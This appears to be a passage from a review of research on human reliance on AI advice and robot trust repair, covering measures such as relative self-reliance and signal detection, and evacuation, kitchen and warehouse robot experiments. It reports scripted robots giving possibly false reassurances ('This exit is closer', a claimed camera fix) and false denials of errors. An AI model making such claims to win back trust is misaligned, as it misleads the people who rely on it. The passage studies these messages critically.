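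relative self-reliance = right first answers kept ÷ cases where the first answer was right and the advice wrong

Higher is better for both, and a person who always knew whom to believe would score 100% on each. In the hotel example, the calculation goes like this:

| | Before any message | After the apology | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 7 ÷ 28 = 25% | 12 ÷ 28 = 43% | 16 ÷ 28 = 57% |
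| Relative self-reliance | 15 ÷ 18 = 83% | 10 ÷ 18 = 56% | 14 ÷ 18 = 78% |

After the apology, users gain 18 points of relative AI reliance and lose 28 points of relative self-reliance. After the explanation, they gain 32 points of relative AI reliance and lose about 6 points of relative self-reliance.

Schemmer and colleagues also tested their measures on real data from hotel reviews. They asked 200 people to judge 16 reviews each, first alone and then with a program's advice. Half the participants also saw highlights on the words that had most influenced the program. The program was normally right 86% of the time, but the researchers picked the reviews so that half its advice was wrong. Relative AI reliance was 30% without the highlights and 39% with them, a difference on the border of statistical significance. Relative self-reliance was 72% without the highlights and 69% with them, and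 this difference was not significant.

Participants' trust ratings hardly differed, at 4.45 out of 7 without the highlights and 4.40 with them. From the questionnaire alone, researchers would have concluded that the highlights had no effect.

Under-reliance needn't come from distrust of the system either. In He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), *Knowing About Knowing*, 249 people answered logic questions with AI advice, and those who overestimated their own performance tended to under-rely on the AI. A tutorial that showed people their mistakes corrected their view of themselves without changing their trust in the system. But people who had underestimated themselves then relied on the AI less appropriately, perhaps because they now thought they were better than the AI. An apology from the AI would not have corrected either group's misjudgment of their own ability.

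### The lack of an agreed measure

Raees and Papangelis found their 22 studies by searching two databases for work published since 2018, and most appeared between 2023 and 2025. They group the studies by three views of appropriate reliance. Ten studies take what Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, which is based only on the advice and the final decision. Ten use Schemmer and colleagues' approach. The other two use Cabitza and colleagues' "dominance" view to judge whether the technology's influence on a decision helped or harmed.

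The same decision often gets different labels under these views. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, compare all eight combinations of right and wrong first answers, advice and final answers. If a person starts with a wrong answer, receives wrong advice and keeps their original answer, that is over-reliance under the traditional view and detrimental reliance under the dominance view, while Schemmer and colleagues don't count it as reliance.

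The dominance view has its own measure of automation bias. It divides the odds that a case ends with the user giving up a right answer for wrong advice by the odds that it ends with the user rightly refusing such advice. In the hotel example, this ratio is 0.18 before any message, 0.78 after the apology and 0.26 after the explanation. The ranking matches the one from relative self-reliance, but converting one figure into the other requires the underlying counts.

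The term "over-reliance rate" has several meanings. Before any message, the users in the hotel example follow 15 of 30 pieces of wrong advice, which gives 50%. They abandon 3 of the 18 correct first answers that the program contradicts, which gives 17%. Raees and Papangelis divide the same 3 cases by all 46 disagreements, which gives 7%. This last rate also falls when the program is wrong less often, even if users are just as gullible. Reports of repair experiments should therefore include the counts behind any over-reliance rate.

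A more important gap for trust repair is that most of the 22 studies measure reliance in one-off interactions. Raees and Papangelis list changes in reliance over time among the subjects researchers have neglected. Trust repair is by definition a change over time. To evaluate it, researchers need to count how often people follow right and wrong advice before the failure, between the failure and the repair message, and after the message, preferably for long enough to see whether the effect lasts.

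The studies are also narrow in their participants, systems and tasks. Twenty recruited people without relevant expertise, mostly crowd workers, and seven used a simulated AI. Nearly all used tasks with a fixed right answer, such as classifying an image or a review. It is harder to count right and wrong advice when a chatbot writes an essay or travel plan, which may be partly right or suit one user better than another.

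### Readiness to follow and the ability to discriminate

Any message that makes people more willing to follow advice will tend to raise relative AI reliance and lower relative self-reliance. To test whether it also changes how well people tell right advice from wrong, researchers can use a method from signal detection theory, which psychologists apply to tasks such as hearing a faint tone in noise.

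Signal detection theory assumes that advice varies in how convincing it seems to the user. Right advice tends to seem more convincing than wrong advice, but some wrong advice seems more convincing than some right advice. The user follows advice that seems convincing enough to pass a threshold. If convincingness follows a bell curve of the same width for both kinds of advice, two numbers describe the user's behaviour. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. A d′ of 0 means that the user can't tell right advice from wrong. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the peaks. A user with a negative c is generally inclined to follow advice, and a user with a positive c is generally reluctant to.

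Both come from the shares of right and wrong advice that the user follows:

d′ = z(share of right advice followed) − z(share of wrong advice followed)

c = −½ × [z(share of right advice followed) + z(share of wrong advice followed)]

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 60% becomes 0.25 and 80% becomes 0.84.

In a hypothetical trust repair experiment, users choose between two options, so rejecting wrong advice means choosing the right answer. After the system fails, they follow 60% of its right advice and 40% of its wrong advice. After it apologises, they follow 80% of its right advice and 63% of its wrong advice.

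| | Before the apology | After the apology |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 60% | 80% |
| Wrong advice followed | 40% | 63% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Criterion (c) | 0 | −0.59 |
| Correct decisions if the AI is right 70% of the time | 60% | 67% |
| Correct decisions if the AI is right 40% of the time | 60% | 54% |

Sensitivity hasn't changed, so the users are no better at recognising good advice. They have lowered their threshold and follow more advice, both good and bad. Because percentages bunch together as they approach 100%, the gap between the rates at which they follow good and bad advice shrinks slightly, from 20 points to 17, which could be mistaken for a loss of discrimination. The z conversion corrects for this bunching.

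Whether the apology helped depends on how often the AI is right. After the apology, users make 20 more correct decisions for every 100 pieces of right advice and 23 fewer for every 100 pieces of wrong advice. If the AI is right 70% of the time, users decide correctly 60% of the time before the apology (0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 60%) and 67% afterwards (0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 37%). If the AI is right only 40% of the time, the same change in behaviour reduces correct decisions from 60% to 54%. The gains and losses cancel when the AI is right 23 times out of 43, or about 53% of the time.

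Judged by the agreement rate, the apology would appear to succeed with both systems. Agreement rises from 54% to 75% with the better system and from 48% to 70% with the worse one, so the apology would appear slightly more effective with the worse system, where it does harm.

Schemmer and colleagues take the 72% relative self-reliance in the group without highlights as a sign that participants could recognise wrong advice. That group kept 72% of its right first answers when given wrong advice, so it switched to wrong advice 28% of the time. It switched to right advice 30% of the time. The same calculation gives a d′ of about 0.04 for these rates, which means participants barely distinguished right advice from wrong. They kept most of their right answers because they seldom switched, whether the advice was right or wrong.

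With the highlights, participants switched to right advice 39% of the time and to wrong advice 31% of the time, a d′ of about 0.23. Schemmer and colleagues argue that the highlights can't just have increased reliance in general, because that would have significantly reduced self-reliance. But if the highlights had only made people more willing to follow advice, switches to wrong advice would have risen by about 9 points, and the data don't exclude a fall in self-reliance of that size. The reported test statistic implies a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 10 points to a rise of about 5. The data favour some improvement in discrimination but don't rule out a simple increase in willingness to follow advice.

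*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) interprets a similar result more cautiously. In two comparisons, adding explanations to an AI's advice raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points. But participants did not get better at catching the AI's errors, overriding wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them. The paper warns against taking the overall gain as evidence that explanations help people tell right advice from wrong. In Casolin and colleagues' study of 274 participants, explanations that included examples were associated with more reliance on wrong advice, although they seemed to make the AI's predictions easier to interpret.

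Signal detection needs a good number of system errors. A system that is right 80% of the time gives only four pieces of wrong advice in 20 trials, too few to estimate how a user responds to wrong advice. Experimenters can pool participants, but pooling people with different thresholds tends to understate how well each of them discriminates. It is better to run more trials, or to include more wrong advice and then calculate what the same behaviour would produce at the system's normal accuracy. That calculation assumes that the extra errors don't change people's behaviour, which experimenters would have to check.

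### What each kind of mistake costs

How much a change in threshold matters depends on the decisions at stake. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) measures both readiness and discrimination by their effect on results. It starts from a contradiction in earlier research. When people with AI advice do better than they would alone but worse than the AI would alone, they seem to rely on it too little. Yet when researchers examined individual decisions in such studies, they found that most of the loss came from accepting wrong advice, which is usually defined as over-reliance.

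Guo and colleagues define the reliance level as the probability that a person goes with the AI when the two disagree. They imagine a rational decision-maker who sees the case, the person's first answer and the AI's advice, knows how likely each answer is to be right, and picks the better one. This decision-maker's performance is the benchmark, and how often they side with the AI is the appropriate reliance level. The baseline is the better of the results from always following the AI and always following the person. The difference between the baseline and the benchmark is the most that combining the person's and the AI's answers can add.

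The final step is to imagine an equally well-informed decision-maker who must follow the AI exactly as often as the real person did. Guo and colleagues call this decision-maker's shortfall against the benchmark reliance loss, because it comes from relying on the AI too much or too little. Any further loss by the real person comes from following the AI in the wrong cases and is called discrimination loss.

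In the hotel example, suppose 30 of the 46 disagreements are about short reviews, where the program is right 24 times, and 16 are about long ones, where it is right 4 times. A user who knew this would follow the program on every short review and ignore it on every long one, getting 24 short reviews and 12 long ones right. Adding the 42 reviews that both get right makes 78 right decisions. The baseline is the 70 that the program gets right alone, so combining it with a user can add at most 8. The appropriate reliance level is 30 out of 46, or 65%, well above any of the users' levels.

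| Right decisions out of 100 | Before any message | After the apology | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achieved by the users | 64 | 64 | 72 |
| Best possible at the same switch rate | 66 | 72 | 72 |
| Lost by switching too rarely | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Lost by switching in the wrong cases | 2 | 8 | 0 |

After the apology, users lose 6 fewer decisions by switching too rarely but 6 more by switching in the wrong cases. They now follow the program about as well as if they picked 20 disagreements at random. Those who heard the explanation switch just as often, but only on short reviews. They could still gain by trusting the program more, while the apology group would benefit more from learning when to trust it. (Guo and colleagues divide the losses by the possible gain, here 8, which allows comparisons between experiments.)

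Guo and colleagues also reanalysed three published experiments. In one, Bansal and colleagues had people answer law school admission test questions with advice from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Adding explanations didn't improve the results, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that the explanations had caused over-reliance. Guo and colleagues confirmed that people followed the AI too often, but this worsened their results very little. Nearly all the loss in performance came from following the AI on the wrong questions. Teaching these participants to trust the AI less would therefore have barely improved their results.

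Another of the experiments, by Lai and Tan, used fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better than the participants that even a perfectly rational decision-maker would have gained little from adding their judgments to the AI's. Guo and colleagues conclude that the design was poorly suited to studying whether people and AI can do better together. A repair experiment could have the same problem. If the system is far better than its users after the apology, they should follow nearly all its advice, so any message that increases compliance will appear successful.

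To apply the framework, researchers must decide what a rational person could have known, which is difficult in practice. Guo and colleagues' main analysis treats every outcome as knowable from the information on display, which sets the benchmark too high and can make discrimination loss look larger than it is. They repeated the analysis with similar cases grouped together, which sets the benchmark too low, and report that their conclusions held. In a scripted repair experiment, researchers can avoid the problem by deciding in advance which cases the system gets wrong and what signs of the error the user can see.

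### When it makes sense to follow wrong advice

All the rates in this section count following wrong advice as a mistake, but following it can be reasonable. Someone who takes an umbrella because a reliable forecast predicted rain has not made a mistake if the day stays dry. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) distinguishes outcome-graded reliance, which is judged by whether the advice was right, from strategy-graded reliance, which is judged by whether following it was sensible given what the person could expect.

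Schemmer and colleagues accept the point for some errors. If a system's errors are random and nobody can detect them, people should always follow it if it is more accurate than they are on average and never follow it if it is less accurate. They cite automation that is right 99% of the time and a person who is right 50% of the time. Someone who sensibly followed such a system every time would score zero on relative self-reliance. They intend their measures for systems whose errors follow a pattern that people could learn.

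In the invented repair example, users have a d′ of 0.51, which means they can barely tell right advice from wrong. If the AI is right 70% of the time, their best strategy is to follow about 97% of its right advice and 92% of its wrong advice. That makes 70.4% of their decisions correct, compared with 70% if they followed everything. An over-reliance rate of 92% would look terrible in a published study, but lowering it would make their decisions worse unless they also got better at telling right advice from wrong.

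The objection therefore shows that a lower over-reliance rate isn't always better. It doesn't justify counting compliance as success, because whether a strategy is sensible depends on how reliable the system is. If a fault has cut the AI's accuracy to 40%, users who still follow 97% of right advice and 92% of wrong advice will make only 44% of their decisions correctly. Without getting any better at telling right advice from wrong, they could reach 63% by following about 29% of right advice and 15% of wrong advice. An apology that restores their old habits leaves their accuracy 19 points lower than it could be. To judge their strategy fairly, experimenters also need to consider what users had reason to believe about the fault, since someone falsely told that engineers had fixed it may be following a sensible strategy.

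Fok and Weld suggest making the general level of trust less important by letting people check each answer. In their example, if an AI claims a maze has a way out and highlights the path, a person can trace it in seconds without needing to trust the AI. Their table of published results covers 29 tasks. In all five where the explanation allowed people to check the answer, people and AI together did better than either alone. This happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three, showing the AI's advice and confidence without an explanation also produced a gain. An apology gives users nothing to check, so any change it makes in their reliance has to come through their general view of the system.

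The sensible strategy also depends on how much harm errors do. The 53% break-even point holds only if following wrong advice does as much harm as following right advice does good. If it does three times as much harm, as it might when the advice is about which medicine to take, the AI would have to be right about 78% of the time before the same apology did more good than harm. The 70% system's apology would then do more harm than good, even though it raised users' accuracy by seven points.

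## Following a robot that has just failed: evacuation and compliance studies

In an evacuation experiment, reliance is a single choice. When an alarm sounds and a robot points towards an exit, the participant either follows it or goes another way. Following is a form of compliance, because the robot is giving an instruction. One group of researchers published two such experiments within about a year, and treated following as repaired trust in one and as over-trust in the other.

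### Messages during a fire alarm

Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2015), in *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair*, ran the first experiment online, in a simulated office building. A small robot with two arms led each participant to a meeting room, pointing the way. It took one group there directly and everyone else on a detour through and around another room. Participants then said whether the robot had done a good job, and read that a fire alarm had gone off and that they would not survive unless they got out quickly. They had 30 seconds. The robot pointed to an unmarked exit, while an ordinary exit sign pointed to another about the same distance away.

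The robot communicated through speech bubbles. Some participants saw an apology or a promise when they reached the meeting room, right after the detour. Others saw one during the alarm, while deciding where to go. Another group read "This exit is closer" during the alarm, and one group saw an empty bubble, which tested whether a bubble alone would draw people to the robot.

The text of the study gives percentages only for the two groups that saw no bubble. The other counts below follow from the group sizes, the p-values and the total of 170 followers. (The printed chi-square values don't match their p-values, but the p-values each fit only one whole number of followers.)

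| Route and message | When the bubble appeared | Followed the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Direct route, no message | – | 40 of 56 (71%) |
| Detour, no message | – | 14 of 58 (24%) |
| Detour, empty bubble | During the alarm | 15 of 38 (39%) |
| Detour, apology for taking so long | After the detour | 14 of 34 (41%) |
| Detour, promise to do better "next time" | After the detour | 10 of 25 (40%) |
| Detour, apology for taking so long | During the alarm | 21 of 34 (62%) |
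| Detour, promise to do better "this time" | During the alarm | 26 of 33 (79%) |
| Detour, "This exit is closer" | During the alarm | 30 of 41 (73%) |

All three messages given during the alarm raised compliance significantly above 24%, but neither of the earlier messages did. Robinette and colleagues conclude that timing is critical and advise that a robot should wait to address its mistake until the next time someone has to decide whether to trust it.

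The evidence on timing is weaker than this suggests. In the two early-message groups combined, 24 of 59 people followed the robot, and the difference from the group without a message is not quite significant (p is about 0.06). The late apology did not do significantly better than the early one or the empty bubble. Only the promise worked clearly better late than early, but its wording had also changed.

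The researchers also excluded the 29% of participants who couldn't identify the robot's message afterwards. Judging by the group sizes, almost all of them came from the groups that saw a bubble. The people who remained in those groups had been paying attention to the robot, which may partly explain why even an empty bubble seemed to attract followers.

A recovery score compares each of these groups with the 71% who followed after a direct route and the 24% who followed after a detour. The late apology scores 80%, "This exit is closer" scores 104% and the late promise scores 116%. People who had seen the robot fail and then promise to improve followed it slightly more often than people who had never seen it fail. That difference could easily be chance, but on a recovery score it appears as more than full repair.

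### What participants had to go on

In the simulation, following the robot was about as good as following the sign, because the robot led to a real exit roughly as close as the marked one. Of the 149 people who did not follow the robot, 144 found an exit and five ran out of time. Whether a group trusted the robot therefore made very little difference to how well it did. An over-reliance rate cannot be calculated, because the robot never gave anyone wrong directions in the emergency.

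Participants couldn't know this when they made their choice, because they had seen the robot make only one trip. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for estimating a success rate from very few trials, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. It puts the chance of a direct route at one in three after a detour and two in three after a direct trip. Most people would expect an exit sign to be more reliable than either estimate, and participants had 30 seconds to get out, which left no time for a detour. On this evidence, the 126 people who took the nearby marked exit chose sensibly.

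The messages could have changed that judgement only by providing evidence about the robot. The promise to do better "this time" came true because the researchers had scripted a direct route to an exit, but they could have displayed the same promise on a robot that was not heading for an exit. "This exit is closer" was not necessarily true even in the experiment, as Robinette and colleagues acknowledge, and participants did not try to check it. The researchers conclude from the message's success that a robot must give relevant information if people are to overlook an earlier error, but its success also shows that the information needn't be correct.

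The effect of timing, if real, is hard to explain as participants learning about the robot's reliability. Only a one-question survey and a short description of the emergency separated the two moments, and participants remembered the early messages. If an apology is evidence that the robot will now do better, it is equally good evidence a minute earlier. Robinette and colleagues suggest that a promise about "next time" is less convincing because there may never be a next time. That is plausible for a promise, but it fits an apology less well, because an apology is about the past whenever the robot makes it.

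Forgetting may also play a part. Wagner's slides on this research, *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations*, give later figures of 23% for an early message and 70% for a late one, compared with 33% and 58% with a smaller survey. The slides also list new messages in which the robot claimed that the cause of the detour was gone, such as "I had trouble seeing the room, but I fixed my camera." A true statement of this kind would be a good reason to trust the robot again, but this was a simulation, with no camera to fix.

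The group's earlier experiments with simulated mazes come closer to a test of calibration. In *The Effect of Robot Performance on Human-Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, Robinette, Wagner and Howard (2015) let people choose whether to use a robot guide in each of two rounds. The robot always performed the same way in both rounds, so anyone who expected a bad guide to be bad again was right. About half the participants reported less trust after poor guidance, and that loss of trust made their expectations more accurate. In the repair study, the group used the same kind of failure to lower trust and then looked for ways to restore it.

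### The same choice in real smoke

Robinette, Li, Allen and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, moved the experiment into a real building. A robot secretly controlled by an experimenter led each person to a meeting room. It went directly for 13 people and wandered on the way for another 13. While participants read an article and completed a survey, the researchers filled the corridor with artificial smoke, which set off the fire alarm. When participants opened the door, the robot was pointing them away from the route they had come by and away from a marked emergency exit.

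All 26 participants followed the robot, including the 13 who had seen it perform badly a few minutes earlier. Ubergizmo (2016), a technology news site, reported that 30 people had started the study, that the researchers excluded two for unrelated reasons and that another two stayed in the room. If so, the 26 are only the people who left the room, and the count omits two who did not follow the robot. With only 13 people in a group, the true rate of following could also be as low as about 75% even if all 13 followed. That is still three times the rate in the simulation after a detour with no message.

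The researchers then tested worse failures on 16 more people. Computerworld describes one variant in which the robot stopped moving before the emergency and a researcher told participants that it had broken down. In another variant, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit. According to Wagner's slides, six people took part in that variant. Two followed the robot's direction and two stayed beside it, so most did not take the safe route back to the entrance.

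*Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon* (Wagner, Robinette and Howard, 2018) reports that, across all the variants, 27 of the 29 people who had seen the robot fail followed it or stood by it. Robinette's count of all 42 participants, in Bioscience Technology's *Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?* (2016), differs by one person. He says 37 followed the robot, two waited with it and three left by the marked exit.

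The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* quotes the researchers calling the result "concerning", because people still believed in the robot's stated purpose after seeing it fail. Yet the simulation study had counted the same behaviour as a success. Participants in the main experiment saw a robot take a detour, then followed it to a real exit when a marked one was available. The physical robot did not apologise, and an apology could not have increased compliance, which was already 100%.

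The researchers called this over-trust based on whether people had good reason to follow the robot, given what they had seen. They couldn't have based it on a bad outcome in the building, because the robot's exit was real in both studies. Their standard is fair, but it applies just as well to the simulation. Only the dark-room variant clearly tested bad directions, and its six participants are too few for a good estimate of how common that mistake would be.

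The difference between the simulation and the building has several possible explanations. The researchers suggested, according to Georgia Tech Research Institute, that the robot became an "authority figure" under the pressure of an emergency. The robot's physical presence may also matter. Wagner and colleagues cite a study by Bainbridge and colleagues in which people threw books in the trash when a robot in the room told them to, but not when it gave the instruction by video.

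The physical experiment may also have barely measured trust. Many participants did not notice the exit sign and concentrated on the robot. Some realised that the smoke was part of an experiment, and others saw it but did not feel in immediate danger. Wagner and colleagues define trust as a belief that someone will reduce a risk one has chosen to take, so a person who sees no risk or no alternative is not showing trust by following the robot. Afterwards, 81% said that following the robot meant they had trusted it, but Wagner and colleagues think that people inferred their trust from having followed it. If so, the questionnaire is not independent evidence of trust.

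People can also comply with a robot they suspect. Wagner and colleagues describe an experiment by Booth and colleagues in which a robot asked people to let it into a locked student dormitory. Fifteen of them thought it might be carrying a bomb, and 13 of those 15 let it in.

### A kitchen robot that admits its mistakes

In *What If It Is Wrong*, Karli, Cao and Huang (2023) examined robot authority by having people pretend to cook two recipes with a robot arm that handed them the ingredients. The robot acted as either a "supervisor", which told people what to do at each step and passed them what they needed, or a "subordinate", which waited for them to ask for each item. In each recipe the robot handed over one wrong ingredient, either a mushroom in place of sausage or zucchini in place of spinach, and later supplied the right one.

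In the first recipe, the robot said nothing about its error. In the second, it said three seconds after its error that it thought it had made a mistake, then either promised to do better next time or explained that its vision system sometimes confused foods of the same colour. Participants filled in a trust questionnaire, scored from 0 to 100, after each recipe.

Trust rose by 9.2 points among people who heard the promise and by 4.5 points among those who heard the explanation, so Karli and colleagues conclude that promises repair trust better. But the robot made one error in every recipe, and the session ended before it could keep its promise. In the explanation, the robot at least told users when to check what it hands them. It also told them that the weakness recurs, which is a good reason for trust to rise less. Part of the increase in both groups may reflect growing familiarity with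 the robot, because everyone did the silent recipe first and no group did two silent recipes in a row.

Karli and colleagues recorded whether people followed the robot when it was wrong. They counted "improper compliance" whenever someone chopped the wrong ingredient or put it in the pot. This happened in 9 of 30 recipes with the supervisor robot and in none of 35 with the subordinate one. In four of the nine cases the person hadn't noticed the error, and in the other five the person pointed it out aloud but cooked with the wrong ingredient anyway.

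These figures exclude five people who worked with the supervisor robot but did not rate it as having much authority. They were probably less inclined than the others to obey it, so excluding them may have inflated the rate. Even if none of them used a wrong ingredient, the rate would still be 9 in 40, or 23%. A bigger problem is that the two robots differed in more than authority. Someone who had just asked the subordinate robot for sausage knew what should arrive and could easily spot a mushroom. This may explain the lower rate with that robot as much as its status does.

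Of the 15 people in the supervisor group, eight used the wrong ingredient in the first recipe, when the robot kept quiet, and one did in the second, when it admitted the error. Over the same period, the group's average trust rose by about 10 points. If Karli and colleagues had measured repair by compliance with the robot, they would have had to report that the repair failed, even though participants had become better at rejecting a wrong ingredient.

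Some of that improvement may have come from practice, since by the second recipe people had already seen the robot make one mistake. But the admission probably helped too. Karli and colleagues report that it usually came while people were still hesitating over the ingredient, and that nobody used the wrong one during or after it. Unlike a general apology, it identified the item in front of them as wrong. The admission may also justify some increase in trust, because a robot that reports its errors is safer to work with than one that makes the same errors silently. But a real robot would have to detect its own mistakes, whereas the researchers scripted them here.

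This suggests the opposite of the advice from the evacuation simulation. More people may follow a robot that waits to mention a mistake until it next needs their trust, but they don't know about the mistake in the meantime. In the kitchen, even a minute's delay could have let the mushroom go into the pot.

A test of appropriate reliance needs people's responses to both right and wrong items, but Karli and colleagues scored compliance only when the robot delivered the wrong item. They did not report how often people hesitated over the right items or refused them, so the experiment can't show whether the admission made people better at telling right items from wrong ones or more suspicious in general. The signal detection measures could have separated these two effects if the study had also counted responses to the right ingredients.

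### When following makes sense

There are strong reasons to want people to follow emergency robots. According to Wagner's slides, people tend to leave a building through the door they came in by, and crowding at choke points caused many of the 100 deaths in the Station nightclub fire of 2003. A robot that directs some of the crowd to other exits could prevent this, but only if people follow its directions. Robinette, Wagner and Howard ask in *Building and Maintaining Trust Between Humans and Guidance Robots in an Emergency* how many evacuees would have to trust a robot before more of them survived. From that point of view, a robot that only 24% of people will follow after one slow trip to a meeting room is a failure, and a message that persuades more of them is useful.

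The robot also doesn't have to be very reliable to be worth following. Suppose someone in an unfamiliar building has a 40% chance of finding a way out in time alone. A robot that gets people out 60% of the time is the better choice, even if it has failed before. Some participants in the maze experiments reasoned this way, saying they no longer trusted the robot but used it again because a poor guide seemed better than none. But if a clearly lit sign would get people out 95% of the time, following the robot is a mistake, and a message that persuades them to follow it lowers their chance of getting out.

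In the physical study, participants who had not noticed the exit sign were closer to the first situation than the second. Given what they had noticed, they may have been right to follow the robot. Making the sign easier to see would have helped them more than lowering their trust.

A detour on the way to a meeting room is also weak evidence about how a robot will behave in a fire. The simulated robot reached the room, and in the emergency it led people straight to an exit. Participants who refused to follow it may have overreacted, in which case the late messages corrected an estimate that was too low. This is a good defence of those messages, but only because we know this robot's directions in the emergency were sound.

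Later work gives little evidence that people in real buildings follow robots too rarely. *When Should a Robot Apologize?*, by Nayyar and Wagner (2018), continued the research on timing and warned that people may trust robots to do more than they can. In *Characterizing evacuee behavior during a robot guided evacuation* (2023), researchers set off a smoke alarm without warning during an experiment with 112 people. The robot offered to lead them to a distant, less familiar exit, and about 95% followed it. In the abstract of a talk published by the University of Notre Dame, *Understanding Human-Robot Trust During Emergencies* (2024), Wagner wrote that people tend to rely on robots when they shouldn't and may put themselves at greater risk by doing so.

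## Apologies and promises from systems that go on failing

Someone who has seen a robot fail once can't know whether the failure was typical, and they can't find out if the experiment ends soon after the apology. In a few experiments, the system keeps working after it apologises or promises to improve, and then fails again, so people can compare the message with what the system does next.

### Three wrong boxes out of ten

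Esterwood and Robert (2023), in *Three Strikes and you are out!*, tested whether the four common repair messages (apologies, denials, explanations and promises) can restore trust after repeated failures. Esterwood (2023), in *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction*, describes the task, which takes place in a simulated warehouse. A robot picks a box from a pile and presents it to the participant, who compares the box's serial number with the one on a monitor, then approves or rejects the box. The pair handle ten boxes, gaining a point for each correct box they process and losing one for each wrong box. The monitor shows their score and time. The robot presents a wrong box three times, and after each one it gives the message assigned to that participant.

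At the end, participants answered nine questions about the robot's trustworthiness, covering its ability, integrity (honesty and keeping to principles) and benevolence (acting for others rather than for itself). None of the messages fully restored overall trustworthiness, and none restored ability or integrity. Apologies, explanations and promises restored benevolence about equally well, while denials did worst throughout.

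Esterwood and Robert mostly present this as bad news. In *Robot* (2023), a University of Michigan School of Information news release about the 240-participant experiment, Robert says the result supports the adage "three strikes and you're out". Esterwood adds that a robot able to learn from its mistakes may never get the chance to do better, so people lose its benefits. Robert expects some workers to bypass such a robot, perform worse as a result and perhaps lose their jobs. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026), which proposes a way for robots to choose their responses to failures, describes the messages as losing their ability to restore trust as failures accumulate.

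The robot's record supports a different reading. It got three boxes in ten wrong, so it was right 70% of the time. In Esterwood and Robert's *Having the Right Attitude*, a 2022 study of 100 people with the same task, the errors came at boxes 3, 6 and 9. They chose 70% because earlier research had found that automation improves performance only if it is right more than 67% of the time. On that schedule, the robot had been right on two boxes out of three, four out of six and six out of nine when it gave its messages, so its record was at the 67% threshold each time.

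The rule of succession, used earlier for the evacuation robot, roughly estimates what a sensible observer would expect from the next box.

| | Right boxes so far | Estimated chance that the next is right |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first failure | 2 of 2 | 75% |
| After the first failure | 2 of 3 | 60% |
| Before the second failure | 4 of 5 | 71% |
| After the second failure | 4 of 6 | 63% |
| Before the third failure | 6 of 8 | 70% |
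| After the third failure | 6 of 9 | 64% |
| At the end | 7 of 10 | 67% |

This observer's estimate falls by 15 points after the first failure, about 9 after the second and about 6 after the third. It partly recovers between failures but never returns to 75%. A person who behaved this way would be classed as someone whose trust no message could fully repair, although they would only be tracking the robot's record on the boxes. Ten boxes are enough to rule out a perfect robot but too few to estimate its accuracy precisely (the exact 95% interval runs from 35% to 93%).

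Esterwood notes that participants rated trustworthiness only once. "Fully repaired" therefore can't mean a return to an earlier rating. The natural comparison is with a group whose robot made no errors, which Esterwood and Robert did include in a later study. If that was the standard, full repair would mean people rating a robot that was wrong three times in ten as highly as one that was never wrong, and it is good that the messages didn't achieve this.

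The single rating also can't support the claim in *WSM-Aware HRI* that messages become less effective. To test that claim, the experimenters would have needed ratings after the first failure, when the messages might have worked better or just as badly. Esterwood acknowledges this limitation.

The ratings of ability and benevolence also fit the second reading. An apology is at least some evidence of goodwill, but it doesn't outweigh the direct evidence about ability that a wrong box provides. Participants seem to have accepted the apology as a sign of good intentions without concluding that the robot was any better at finding boxes. The denials probably failed for a similar reason. In the 2022 study, the robot claimed to have picked the correct box when the participant could see that the serial numbers didn't match.

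A robot that is right 70% of the time can still be worth having. It needs an average of 1.43 attempts to produce the right box (1 ÷ 0.7), so it saves a worker time if each attempt, including the check, takes less than 70% of the time the worker would need to fetch the box. Someone who refuses to work with such a robot after three errors makes the mistake Lee and See call disuse, and Esterwood is right to worry about it.

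But working with the robot on these terms takes very little trust. In the 2022 version, loading a right box earned a point, loading a wrong one lost a point, and rejecting a box had no effect on the score. A participant who checked every serial number would finish with 7 points, compared with 4 for one who approved everything. Participants who kept checking had nothing to gain from a higher opinion of the robot. They also couldn't stop using it, so the experiment provides no evidence that their lower opinion would have led them to stop.

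### Ratings around each failure

Participants in the 2022 study and a larger later one reported their trust before and after each failure, so the results show whether each message worked. The robot apologised by saying it was sorry it "got the wrong box that time", and it promised to do better next time and get the right box. Its explanation was "I see, that was the wrong serial number", which describes the error without giving a cause. This gave participants no more information than the apology did about when to expect another wrong box, so it is a weak test of explanations.

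The promise came true in a literal sense, because the robot got the next box right after each error. It then failed two boxes later. Most people would take the promise to cover the robot's performance from then on, and anyone who did saw the robot break it twice.

According to Esterwood, the messages in the 2022 study significantly affected trust only after the second failure. The experiment would have found no significant effect if it had stopped after one failure or measured trust only after the third, even though the robot and the wording were the same throughout. Some of the disagreement between published repair studies could come from differences in how many failures they include and when they measure trust.

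In *The theory of mind and human–robot trust repair*, Esterwood and Robert (2023) divided 400 people equally among five conditions. In one, the robot made no errors. In the other four, it made errors on the same schedule and either apologized, made a promise, issued a denial or stayed silent. They replaced 296 people who failed attention checks, so the final participants were probably more alert to the robot's mistakes than ordinary workers would be.

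Trust fell significantly less at the second failure than at the first, as the sensible observer's trust does. The third fall did not differ significantly from the first, which fits the observer's pattern less well. Letting each message's effect change from one failure to the next didn't significantly improve the statistical model, so there was no clear sign that the messages became less effective with repetition.

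Participants lost less trust after an apology if, before the task, they had rated the robot as more capable of conscious experience, such as feeling fear or pain. That rating did not measure how well the robot did its work. Each extra point on the scale was associated with a change in trust that was 0.44 points more favourable when the robot apologised and 0.15 points more favourable when it stayed silent. Denials also worked better on people who thought the robot could feel, but promises did not.

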